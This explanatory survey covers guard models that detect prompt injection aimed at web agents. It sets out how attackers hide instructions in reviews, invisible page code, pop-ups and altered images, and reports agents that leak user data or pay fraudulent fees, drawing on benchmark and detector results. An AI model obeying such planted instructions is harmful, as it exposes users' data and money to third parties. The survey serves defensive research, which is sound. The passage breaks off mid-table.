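# Guard models for web agents: detecting instructions hidden in page text and screenshots

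## What does a web agent read, and how can a page give it orders?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating in a browser. People use web agents to compare prices, book travel, fill in forms and answer messages. A language model chooses each action, and ordinary software performs it. The model is usually a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Because the model reads whatever the page contains, anyone who can write on the page can try to steer the agent by putting instructions there, which security researchers call prompt injection. A guard model is a separate model that inspects the same page and labels it malicious or benign, so that the software can stop the agent before it follows injected instructions.

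### One step of the loop

The weakness comes from the agent's normal operation, which runs in a loop. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes one pass through this loop in compact notation.

The user gives an instruction, I. At step t the web page is in state eₜ, and the agent receives an observation of it, obₜ = {Sₜ, Tₜ}. Sₜ is a screenshot, and Tₜ is the processed HTML, meaning the page's code stripped down to the text and elements that go to the model. (Chen and colleagues drop styling code, scripts and tag attributes, which an agent does not perceive directly and which make the input much longer.) The agent combines I and obₜ with its memory of earlier steps to form an internal state sₜ. The model uses that state to pick an action, aₜ = π(sₜ), where π is the agent's policy, its way of choosing an action based on what it has read. The action is a line of text, for instance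 one that names a button to click. Software turns that line into a real click, the page moves to a new state eₜ₊₁, and the loop repeats with a new observation.

The page text Tₜ and the screenshot Sₜ in an observation can differ. Tₜ may include a customer review far down the page while Sₜ shows only the top. Lettering inside a product photograph appears in Sₜ but usually not in Tₜ.

Not every agent receives both the page text and a screenshot. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second guard-model project with several of the same researchers, divides current agents into those that combine HTML with screenshots, such as the open-source Browser-Use, and those that rely on screenshots alone. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a detector built for screenshot-only agents, lists Anthropic's computer-use agent, OpenAI's browser agent, SeeAct and UI-TARS as examples. Anthropic tells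 users of Claude in Chrome, its browser extension, that Claude takes screenshots of the active tab to understand the page. A text-only guard paired with a screenshot-only agent checks text input that the agent never receives and misses anything that appears only in the image.

### An order in a product review

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest laptop bag in an online shop. The user has an account there, so the agent can see the saved delivery address. In the first step, the agent reads the front page and types a search. In the second, it reads the results and opens the cheapest bag. In the third, it reads the product page, including the customer reviews. One review contains a remark about the zip and an instruction for any AI system reading it to post the user's address in the public question box under the product.

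A shopping agent has to read reviews, and reading this one has not yet done any harm. The model now chooses a₃. It may report the price to the user, as asked, or propose typing the address into the question box and pressing the button. That proposal is only text, so software could still discard it. Once the browser executes it, the address is on a public page and the user cannot take it back. A guard therefore has to return its verdict before the browser executes a₃.

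The case is invented, but OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar one, in which an AI system doing holiday research encounters harmful instructions in a comment on a listing or in a review, then recommends the wrong listing or gives away credit card details. In another explanation, OpenAI borrows two terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the shop, the review is the source and the question box is the sink. The attack also needs an address for the agent to disclose.

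Browsing involves many sources and sinks. Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script could carry instructions, and that a browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. A chatbot that follows the instructions in the same review produces a strange paragraph, which the user can ignore. Du and colleagues argue that web agents are riskier because they turn injected instructions directly into actions in the world.

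### Injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection is text or imagery that an attacker places in content an AI system reads so that the system follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. For web agents, that content is web pages. Chen and colleagues specify in their definition that the user has no malicious intent, and OpenAI describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Security writers often call the injection "indirect" when the attacker has no access to the system and can only leave text for it to find.

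In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and types a request designed to make the model break its developer's rules. The parties at risk are the developer and anyone the forbidden output might harm. Willison (2024), a programmer whose blog did much to spread the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. Confusing the two matters because a safety filter that looks for bad intent in the user's request will find none in a request for a cheap laptop bag. In a prompt injection, I is honest and the malicious instructions are in obₜ.

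Some of the research distinguishes less sharply between prompt injection and jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also counts a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates text of higher authority. This matters little for web agents, since the defence is meant to protect the user.

### Why the model cannot simply ignore the review

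A person who reads that review sees at once that a stranger wrote it and that strangers have no authority over someone else's shopping assistant. The model has much less evidence of who wrote what. Its input is one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words, with the screenshot encoded alongside), which contains the user's request and the stranger's sentence in the same form.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. The centre published the piece in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the input to the database so that it can never be interpreted as a command. This works because a database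 separates commands from data. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

Developers add role tags to the sequence to mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool such as the browser, and they train the model to give tool text no authority. To test how strongly these tags affect the model internally, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained small classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's activations. Since only the tags differed, the classifiers could learn only the tags' effects. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag disagreed, and the results mostly followed the style. Text that resembled a user's message was classified as one even under a tool tag. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases where this measured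 confusion was lowest and in 70% where it was highest.

That is good evidence that the tag is a weak signal, at least for text. The classifiers need a model's activations, so they could cover only models whose internals are accessible. The experiments also do not show how a model treats lettering in a screenshot, but it would be surprising if pictures carried a more reliable mark of authorship.

Published opinions are pessimistic about whether anyone can fix this completely. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that others can talk into misusing its privileges, and thinks injection may never be totally mitigated. OpenAI, which sells a browser with a built-in agent, has conceded much the same, according to *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025, in *Fortune*). The preprint *On the Inseparability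 of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further. It claims a mathematical proof that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that maps instructions and data into one shared space of numerical representations, unless its architecture enforces a separation. Even if the proof holds, it leaves open whether an attack succeeds one time in three or one time in ten thousand, and guard models are meant to lower that rate.

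### What a guard model has to do

Chen and colleagues tested whether a warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, would make an agent more careful. On Amazon shopping tasks, attacks on a Browser-Use agent succeeded 96.5% of the time without the warning and 93% with it. They argue that because the agent's reasoning is tied to finishing the task, it puts following instructions ahead of safety analysis. They therefore use a second model, which has no task to finish, to check for attacks.

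Cao and colleagues define the guard as a function G(I, xₜ) → {0, 1}, which takes the user's instruction I and the observed page xₜ and returns one of two labels. If the label is "malicious", the software holds back the agent's action.

The guard's function is hard to learn, though it is easy to write down. In the laptop-bag case, the guard receives the same review as the agent, including the sentence addressed to AI systems, and has to treat that sentence as evidence about the page rather than follow it. But the guard is also a language model. Like the agent, it reads its input as a single sequence of tokens and is poor at distinguishing who wrote each part. This makes it vulnerable in the same way, and an attacker who knows about the guard can write text to fool it too.

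Harmless pages make detection harder because they also contain many commands. The shop's checkout page, for example, includes an instruction to enter a delivery address, which is appropriate if the user wants to buy. Cao and colleagues report that many existing guards wrongly flag tutorials and support pages for their instruction-like language. Knowing the user's task helps, since a request for an address fits a purchase but not a price comparison. Du and colleagues' detector receives only the screenshot, so it is simple to attach to any agent but cannot check a page's instructions against the user's task.

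### Four measures

Four measures describe how well this works, but studies do not always report the same ones. As an example, a hypothetical guard inspects 100 malicious and 100 benign pages.

| | Guard flags the page | Guard passes the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign pages | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Recall is the share of malicious pages that the guard flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign pages that it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are malicious, here 90 of 95, or about 95%.

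Precision depends on the share of pages that are malicious, so a guard's precision in a test may not hold in daily use. Suppose the same guard, with the same recall and false positive rate, inspects 100,000 pages of which only 100 are malicious. It catches 90 of them but also flags 4,995 benign pages, so its precision drops below 2%.

A guard model can score well on one measure and still be useless. Chen and colleagues ran several detectors on 500 malicious and 500 benign pages. Prompt-Guard-1, a small text classifier from Meta, reached a recall of 93.4% with a precision of 53.56%, which implies that it also flagged about 405 of the 500 benign pages. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, flagged no benign pages but missed about half the attacks (recall 49.8%).

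The fourth measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It can't be calculated from the table, which contains only the guard's verdicts on pages, because an attack's success also depends on what the agent does with the pages the guard passes. If, for example, the agent would obey 40 of the 100 malicious pages without a guard, and the ten pages the guard missed are typical, about four attacks succeed. If those ten are the most persuasive pages, all ten attacks may succeed, and if the agent would have ignored all ten, none does. A recall of 90% is therefore compatible with any attack success rate from 0 to 10%. The rate can be higher if the software lets the user overrule the guard, because a user may approve an action on a page that the guard correctly flagged.

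Chen and colleagues' results show how far a guard's recall can differ from the protection it gives a working agent. The larger of their two guards had a recall of 87.58% on VPI-Bench, a benchmark of visual prompt injections, so it missed about one malicious page in eight. They then ran it beside working agents on the benchmark's Amazon, Booking and BBC tasks. Attacks on a Claude agent succeeded in 16.7% to 36.7% of cases without the guard, depending on the site, and in 0% to 1.7% with it. The low rate is partly because the Claude agent resisted most attacks even without a guard. The Browser-Use agent fell for 84.2% to 96.5% of attacks without the guard and none with it. If the guard had missed one page in eight at random, 10% to 12% of the attacks on that agent should have succeeded. Two differences between the tests may explain the gap. The recall figure covers the whole benchmark, while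 the agent test covers only three sites. An agent's run also takes several steps, so a guard that misses the attack at one step may catch it at the next.

Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Ye and colleagues tested whether a web page could make an agent leak a file, and counted an attack as successful when the agent had uploaded the file to a remote server. In one of their stress tests, Cao and colleagues counted a success whenever an attacking text got past the guard, with no agent involved. They reported the rate both per sample and per attempt. If nine attempts on a sample fail and the tenth gets through, the sample counts as a full success in the per-sample rate and as one success in ten in the per-attempt rate.

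## Where do attackers place the instructions?

A guard can flag only what its input contains, so where an attacker places an instruction on the page determines which guards could catch it. The attacker's options depend on how a browser turns page code into a picture and on how much of the page the attacker controls.

### How the code and the screen come apart

A browser downloads a page's code, builds a tree of elements from it and draws those elements on the screen, but much of the code never appears there. Field labels and image descriptions are for screen readers, structured metadata is for search engines, and a link's destination is in the code behind the words a visitor clicks. Styling rules can also hide an element by making it transparent or placing it outside the visible area.

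A customer, a text extractor and a screenshot reader can each get different content from the laptop-bag page. The customer reads the visible reviews and any lettering in the product photograph. The text extractor gets every review and any transparent text, but only a reference to the photograph's image file. The screenshot reader gets roughly what the customer sees, though it may pick up faint print that a person would miss.

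Agents receive web pages in different forms, and an instruction may be present in one form but absent from another. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists six forms: a plain screenshot, a screenshot with numbered boxes around the clickable elements, a text list of those boxes, the page's images with machine-written captions, the raw HTML, and the accessibility tree, which is a simplified outline of the page for assistive software. Even two versions of the HTML can differ. The processed HTML that Chen and colleagues use has no tag attributes, so it omits any label stored in one, but an agent that works from raw HTML reads that label. A guard should therefore get its text in the same form as the agent it protects.

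Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) argue in *EIA* that deleting every invisible element before the agent reads the page could break the site, because many legitimate elements start out transparent, for instance so they can fade in later.

### What a detector has to see

These gaps give four kinds of placement.

| Placement | Person at the screen | Text extractor | Screenshot reader |
|---|---|---|---|
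| Page code only | sees nothing | reads the instruction | sees nothing |
| Rendered image only | sees the instruction | finds nothing | reads the instruction |
| Code and image | sees the instruction | reads the instruction | reads the instruction |
| Image changes without words | notices nothing | finds nothing | receives altered pixels but no words |

In the Environmental Injection Attack (EIA), Liao, Mo and colleagues hid an invisible input field in a page's code, with text meant to make the agent type the user's personal details there. Their target, SeeAct, decides what to do from the screenshot alone, then uses the HTML to pick the element to act on. The invisible field could therefore mislead only the choice of element. The attack captured single details such as a name, but its success rate for obtaining the user's whole request was 0%, because the screenshot showed a normal page and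 SeeAct decided to type a normal value. When the researchers made the text faintly visible, the success rate for whole requests rose to 16%.

Test sets rarely include image-only attacks, such as lettering in a photograph, as a separate category. Most visible attacks appear in both the screenshot and the page text, since the browser draws the screenshot from the same code that the text comes from. A detector can find the words of these attacks in either source, though it may need both to judge them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a page with a routine-looking notice and a button that leads to the attacker's site. The button's destination is only in the HTML, so a guard that works from screenshots alone lacks the fact that makes the notice malicious.

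Some attacks alter an image without adding readable words. *WebInject* (2025) covers changes to a page's pixels that people cannot perceive but that steer the agent's model. A related attack, VWA-Adv, comes from *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), which built 200 adversarial tasks. As Liu, Wang and colleagues describe it, an ordinary user uploads a slightly altered product image that makes a captioning model write a malicious caption, which the agent receives as text.

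Some malicious texts contain no explicit instructions. Two annotators on the WAInjectBench project checked 991 malicious texts from various attacks and found explicit instructions in 601. The other 390, which came from VWA-Adv and EIA, work by giving the agent false context, such as a misleading caption or field. A filter that searches for commands addressed to an AI system will find none in these texts, and detectors do much worse on such samples, as the next section shows.

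### Who controls the content

Liu, Wang and colleagues also sort attacks by who controls the content. A site's owner can change anything on the page, and their definition of an owner includes an intruder who has taken over the site. An ordinary user can only post what the site accepts, such as a review, a product listing or a picture. Under this scheme, EIA, WebInject and pop-up attacks require an owner's control, while VWA-Adv and attacks through forum posts need only a user account.

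A site owner can use all four placements. Most sites do not let users set a page's styling or metadata, so a user's attack tends to be visible text or an altered picture. A blocklist of malicious websites can stop an agent from opening a fraudulent shop, but it does not protect against a malicious review on a reputable site such as Amazon. On GitLab, where programmers share code and report problems as "issues", trusted and untrusted text can be a few lines apart. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) treats a repository that the agent's user administers as trusted and an issue or comment from an outside account as the attacker's channel.

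Advertisers do not fit either group well. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) notes that an attacker could buy an advertising slot, slip a script into a vulnerable site or email a clickable image. The same difficulty probably explains an inconsistency in *WAInjectBench*, which attributes the attacks in another test set, VPI-Bench, to a malicious user in its table and to the website's owner in its text. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker controls a shop page or sends an email, as any customer of the platform could, without breaking in. But on three of its five platforms the instruction arrives in a pop-up advertisement, which takes more access than posting a review.

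### The test sets

Later sections rely on five test sets that measure success differently, so their success rates are not comparable. Some studies count a click on the injected content, while others require the agent to complete the attacker's whole objective. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* separates three levels of success: diversion, when the agent lands on the attacker's page; engagement, when it interacts with that page; and compromise, when it completes what the attacker wanted. WASP, a benchmark by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), reports both an early and a late measure.

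| Test set | Setting and size | Placement | What counts as success | Result without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | 177 single steps on saved copies of real websites | Page code; faintly visible in one variant | The agent types the true value into the injected field | Up to 70% (SeeAct with GPT-4V) |
| Pop-up attack | 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks | Screenshot, plus a text description where the agent reads one | The agent clicks the pop-up, as a share of the steps that show one | 86% on average (five models of 2024) |
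| VPI-Bench | 306 cases on replicas of five platforms | Code and image | The agent completes the malicious task | 50.0% to 96.5%, depending on the platform (Browser-Use with GPT-5) |
| WASP | 84 cases on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites | Code and image | Early: the agent leaves the user's task. Late: it completes the attacker's | Partial success in up to 86% of cases |
| WAInjectBench | 991 malicious and 2,707 benign texts; 2,022 malicious and 948 benign images | All except lettering in pictures | The detector labels the sample correctly | None, as no agent takes part |

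The two 86% figures measure different things. The pop-up study reports a share of clicks, while WASP reports the share of cases in which an attack partly succeeded.

The results for EIA and the pop-up attack are dated, since their agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024, but they still show how to interpret attack success rates. The 70% for EIA is the best result from 24 combinations of technique and position on the page. The average for each technique with GPT-4V was between 38% and 45%. Without any attack, GPT-4V completed 78% of the steps correctly, so the best attack obtained the data nearly as often as the agent normally completed a step. The weakest model that Liao, Mo and colleagues tested completed only 10% of the steps and leaked correspondingly little, but that protection disappears when the model improves. The theft was also hard to notice, because the agent usually carried on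 with the user's task after a leak.

The default setting for the pop-up attack generously assumed that the attacker knew what the user had asked for and could make the pop-up look relevant. When Zhang and colleagues had a model guess the request from the screen instead, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for GPT-4 Turbo on desktop screenshots, and from 62.1% to 8.0% for GPT-4o on web tasks. The software also ignored clicks on the pop-up and let the agent continue, so the study measured how often agents clicked but not the damage that might follow.

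VPI-Bench tests whether agents carry out malicious tasks placed in pages that imitate Amazon, Booking, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each task, such as finding a private file and sending it to someone, is visible on the page and also present in the HTML, so agents encounter it whether they read screenshots or HTML. About 72% of the cases need access to the user's computer, and the rest need only a browser. Three language models judge by majority vote, using the log of each run, whether the agent attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it. Their verdicts matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completions.

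VPI-Bench's headline figures understate how much attack success rates vary with the platform and the surrounding software. Browser-Use with GPT-5 was most vulnerable on Amazon and BBC News and least vulnerable in email. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed all the malicious tasks on Amazon when it ran inside Browser-Use, and 31.7% when it ran inside Anthropic's own computer-use framework. Cao, Lim and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to Anthropic's extra layer of defence, but the two frameworks ran different sets of cases, so the results are not directly comparable. The user's task also matters. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves composing and sending messages, so an instruction to send another is less out of place.

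These models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better, though they do not seem to be immune. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) inserted deceptive interface elements, such as forged system alerts, into 1,083 agent runs covering websites, desktop and mobile software, documents and video. The attacks still worked across nine models, and telling the model to put safety first lowered the success rate, but not to zero.

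WASP comes closest to the product-review case from the previous section. The attacker has an ordinary account and leaves text in a GitLab issue or a Reddit post. WASP combines 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit, with harmless user tasks such as posting a comment. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts 84 cases, while *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* counts 168, presumably because it lists some variants separately. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), WASP's intermediate rate covers runs in which the attack diverts the agent at any point, and its end-to-end rate covers only those in which the agent completes the injected task.

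Evtimov and colleagues found that agents often started to follow an attack but struggled to complete the attacker's goal, which they call "security by incompetence". *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* later reported lower rates even on the lenient measure, which counts any attack that diverts the agent. Attacks diverted undefended agents in 36.1% to 61.1% of the Reddit cases and 14.6% to 29.2% of the GitLab cases, depending on the model. *WAInjectBench* lists a success rate of up to 97.6% for the WASP attack, but the much lower figure from Evtimov and colleagues, who created the attack, is safer to use.

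A low score on WASP is weak evidence that a defence works. *ceLLMate* (2025) notes that the benchmark covers only two websites and uses fixed attacks, which rarely succeed end to end and which newer models increasingly resist. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) adds that an agent can complete one of the original user tasks without reading the text that contains the injection, so some agents may have avoided the attack only because they never saw it.

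WAInjectBench tests detectors without an agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected texts and screenshots from six attacks, including the four above, and matched the malicious texts with benign ones of the same type, such as comments, emails or captions. They argue that because of this matching, a low false positive rate shows that a detector has picked up the attack itself. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a newer benchmark, disputes this kind of inference. WAInjectBench does not pair each attacked page with the same page minus the attack, so a detector may be reacting to other differences between the two groups. The objection seems right to me at least for emails and messages, where the benign samples come from old spam-filtering collections and the malicious ones from VPI-Bench, so a detector could separate them by style alone.

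### Text against image in one experiment

None of these sets isolates the effect of the channel, because their attacks also differ in many other ways. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied only how the attack was delivered. The researchers used MiniWob++, a collection of small browser tasks, and gave the agent invented personal data to protect. One model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, played both agent and attacker. The attacker always wrote a complete change to the page, and the researchers showed the agent the altered accessibility tree, the altered screenshot or both. They ran 125 tasks eight times in each condition and counted an attack as successful when the private data appeared in the agent's output.

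| What the attack altered | Agent completes the task safely | Attacker obtains the data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9% | not applicable |
| Text only | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Screenshot only | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Both | 15.8% | 35.7% |

The gap of about ten points between text and screenshot is roughly five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between altering the screenshot alone and altering both channels is well within the noise. All three attacks disrupted the user's task equally, but altering the text alone got the agent to give up the data less often than altering the screenshot did.

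Liu, Li and colleagues infer that safety training, which developers do mostly on text, does not carry over to images. A result from the pop-up study supports this inference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the tailored pop-up with a fake virus warning, agents that saw only the screenshot clicked almost as often (90.0%, down from 93.3%). For agents that also received the warning as text, the rate fell from 91.8% to 58.3% on desktop tasks and from 62.1% to 1.1% on web tasks. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that text-based safety training explains the difference.

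However, neither experiment varied the training, so the cause remains a guess. The attacker in the MiniWob++ test designed styled forms and dialogs, which may just be less effective when reduced to a text outline. The result also comes from a single model, which completed little more than a third of the tasks without an attack. If the inference is correct, a guard built on the same kind of model would have the same weakness unless its own training included screenshots. Liu, Li and colleagues respond by retraining the agent, which a later section covers.

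### What people have found on the open web

Google searched for real injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month, and reported the results in April 2026. It first matched known phrases, then used the Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and finally reviewed the results manually. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make an assistant delete the user's files.

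Google reported that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not publish the counts, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands. It judged the attacks unsophisticated and attributed most of them to individual site authors who were experimenting or joking. The archive leaves out most social media, where user-posted injections would probably collect.

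Fraud is better documented in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a mid-2026 report by the security company Zscaler. It describes a fake documentation site for programming software, where text outside the visible area and search-engine metadata both presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step towards fixing an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, then ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four paid the fee: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

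Zscaler also tested whether models would accept a fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It reports in its summary that 2 of 26 models misjudged the site, each under different conditions. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other source. No model accepted the fake when the official site was available for comparison.

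The payment test shows that an attack already online can work on a recent model with a payment tool and no limits, but not that anyone's agent has lost money. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the fake documentation site had received payments, but they were larger than the site demanded, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* may provide more direct evidence of exposure because its test cases are mostly injections observed in production, though that alone does not show how common they are. The frequency of attacks through images is unknown. Google's search matched phrases in page text, so it could not have found words in a photograph or an altered pixel.

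## Can existing filters and general models catch them?

A developer can check pages for injections without training a new guard. Existing options include safety filters that screen chatbot conversations for harmful requests, text detectors that look for injected instructions, a recent detector that uses only screenshots, and capable general models prompted to act as guards. Cao and colleagues tested most of these on WARD-Test, a set of 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign pages. The last column of the table is calculated from their reported accuracy and recall.

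| Detector | Kind | Recall | Benign pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Safety filter | 0% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Safety filter | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Safety filter | 23.2% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Text detector | 9.4% | 0% |
| BrowseSafe | Text detector | 19.4% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | Text detector | 42.6% | 29.6% |
| PromptArmor | Text detector | 53.3% | 44.7% |
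| GPT-5.4 | General model | 92.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model | 96.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 97.4% | 16.5% |

### Safety filters

Meta's Llama Guard models and GuardReasoner-VL check whether a conversation contains harmful material, and their developers trained them mainly against jailbreaks. The review on the laptop-bag page contains neither. Submitting a form, clicking a button or posting an address is harmless in itself. The instruction is an attack only because someone other than the user gave it, and a filter that checks only for harmful content will miss that.

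GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, yet it found none of the attacks. Reasoning is evidently not enough if the model has learned to reason about a different danger. Llama Guard 4 did somewhat better, at 23.2%. This may be partly because one of the six attacker goals in the WARD data is to make the agent produce content that breaks a policy, which a safety filter should recognise.

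These filters' scores also vary a lot between studies. Chen and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 68.95% of the VPI-Bench cases and GuardReasoner-VL flagged 58.87% of the EIA cases. Cao and colleagues got 0% for both. The most likely cause is that the teams used different prompts or processed the pages differently.

The higher figures are weak evidence of detection because both test sets contain only malicious pages. On Chen and colleagues' own set of 500 malicious and 500 benign pages, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 7 of the malicious pages and 11 of the benign ones.

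### Detectors for injected text

Prompt Guard, DataSentinel and PromptArmor target prompt injection, but they were designed for text in general. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta, with 86 million parameters, trained on injections and jailbreaks. Its first version flagged most of the benign pages in Chen and colleagues' test, while the second found only 2.6% of the attacks.

DataSentinel is a language model trained to detect injected instructions against an attacker that kept adapting to it. A simpler method, known-answer detection, inserts a question with a known answer into the text and asks a model to answer it. If the model gives a different answer, an instruction in the text has probably diverted it. PromptArmor uses a separate language model to find and remove injected instructions before the agent reads the text, so its quality depends heavily on that model.

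*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why such detectors struggle with web pages. The detectors look mainly for explicit instructions, which many web attacks do not contain, and the large amount of ordinary text on a page can bury an instruction. In the paper's test, DataSentinel caught every EIA, pop-up and WASP attack, but it also flagged every clean page in three of the five clean groups. On WebInject, the attack that alters pixels, it flagged 28.5% of the altered pages and 28.5% of the same pages before the alteration, so its verdicts did not help distinguish attacked pages from clean ones.

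Cao and colleagues' version of the pop-up test put the pop-ups only in the screenshots, so a text detector had no malicious text to examine. Prompt Guard, DataSentinel, PromptArmor and BrowseSafe all scored about 50% accuracy on a set that was half malicious, no better than guessing. PromptArmor had a recall of 87.92%, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 88% of the benign pages.

### BrowseSafe and its successor

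BrowseSafe is a detector made for web pages. Its developers collected real HTML, inserted synthetic injections into some of it, and fine-tuned a language model on the labelled pages. It classifies each page from its text, without seeing the user's task or a screenshot. On WARD-Test, it flagged no benign pages but missed four in five attacks.

*BrowseSafe++*, which criticises test sets without matched pages, applies the same principle to training. It pairs each attacked page x⁺ with a clean version x⁻ that is the same except for the injection, and trains two small detectors on the pairs under the name BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. Each detector gives a page a score f(x), and training minimises

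L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)).

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty for a wrong label, applied here to each page separately. The last term, weighted by λ, compares the two pages. Softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is close to zero when z is well below zero and grows as z rises, so the softplus penalty is small only if the attacked page scores higher than its clean version by more than the margin m.

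If m is 1, scores of 3.0 for the attacked page and 0.5 for the clean one give a penalty of 0.20 before weighting. If the attacked page scores 0.6 instead, the penalty rises to 1.24. A detector cannot lower the penalty by recognising the site or the topic, because both pages share them.

The text detector has 0.8 billion parameters and reaches an F1 score of 98.29% on HTML, while wrongly flagging 1.35% of benign pages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. On the same pages in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple markup, F1 drops to 93.26% and the false positive rate rises to 7.40%. The screenshot detector reaches an F1 of 93.32% with a false positive rate of 6.08%.

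These scores come from held-out pages in the same collection as the training data, which gives BrowseSafe-Guard an advantage over models that never trained on it. The way pages were selected probably helps every detector. Candidate pages came from a deployed browser agent, whose classifier or list of 25 text patterns had flagged most of them as suspicious. Three general models then voted twice each, and a page stayed in the set only if it got at least four of the six votes. Injections that all of these tools overlook cannot appear in the benchmark, so it can't measure how many of them a detector would miss.

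### WebSentinel

WebSentinel first extracts the parts of a page where an attacker might have inserted something, rather than judging a long page as a whole. Wang and colleagues call these parts segments of interest. The eight types are forms, duplicated elements, pop-ups, comments, GitLab issues, emails, messages, and code that repaints pixels. WebSentinel finds seven of them with fixed code patterns and uses a language model to look for pop-ups, because their code varies too much for fixed patterns.

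A second language model then examines each segment alongside a shortened copy of the page. It checks, for example, whether another element has the same identifier, whether the page already has something that serves the same purpose, whether the segment pressures or misleads the reader, and whether it requests sensitive data without good reason. Another check guards against flagging harmless segments. If any segment fails, WebSentinel flags the page and identifies the segment so the site's owner can remove it.

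On the laptop-bag page, the second model would see the review together with the product description. The checks look for mismatches, such as an instruction to post an address in a review of a zip. When Wang and colleagues withheld the rest of the page, the share of EIA attacks that WebSentinel missed rose from 1.2% to 49.7%, and its false positive rate on ordinary pages rose from 1.3% to 54.8%. When they skipped the extraction step and submitted the whole page, it missed 62.3% of the attacks and flagged 39.5% of the clean pages. The shortening mainly saves money. Without it, the model processed 11 times as many tokens and took about six times as long, for nearly the same accuracy.

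WebSentinel averaged 99.1% accuracy across five kinds of attack and five kinds of clean page. PromptArmor, the best existing detector in the comparison, averaged 87.1%. Both used GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the procedure, not a stronger model.

The high score is weaker evidence of how WebSentinel would handle new attacks, because the eight segment types match the five attacks in the test. Some of the code patterns are specific to Reddit, GitLab or the test pages, and WebSentinel never examines an instruction that falls outside all eight types. The clean pages also contained no duplicated elements or code that repaints pixels, though on the open web a photo editor or browser game may legitimately repaint pixels. For those two types, finding the segment was practically enough to identify the attack, and the test could not show how often WebSentinel would flag a legitimate segment.

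### Three inputs, three results

Published scores for a text detector depend heavily on how the researchers prepared its input. The table gives recall on EIA and VPI-Bench from three studies. Wang and colleagues used webpage text, Cao and colleagues used processed HTML, and Du and colleagues used text extracted from screenshots with text recognition.

| Detector and attacks | Webpage text | Processed HTML | Text recognised in screenshots |
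|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, EIA | 98.2% | 99.0% | 39% |
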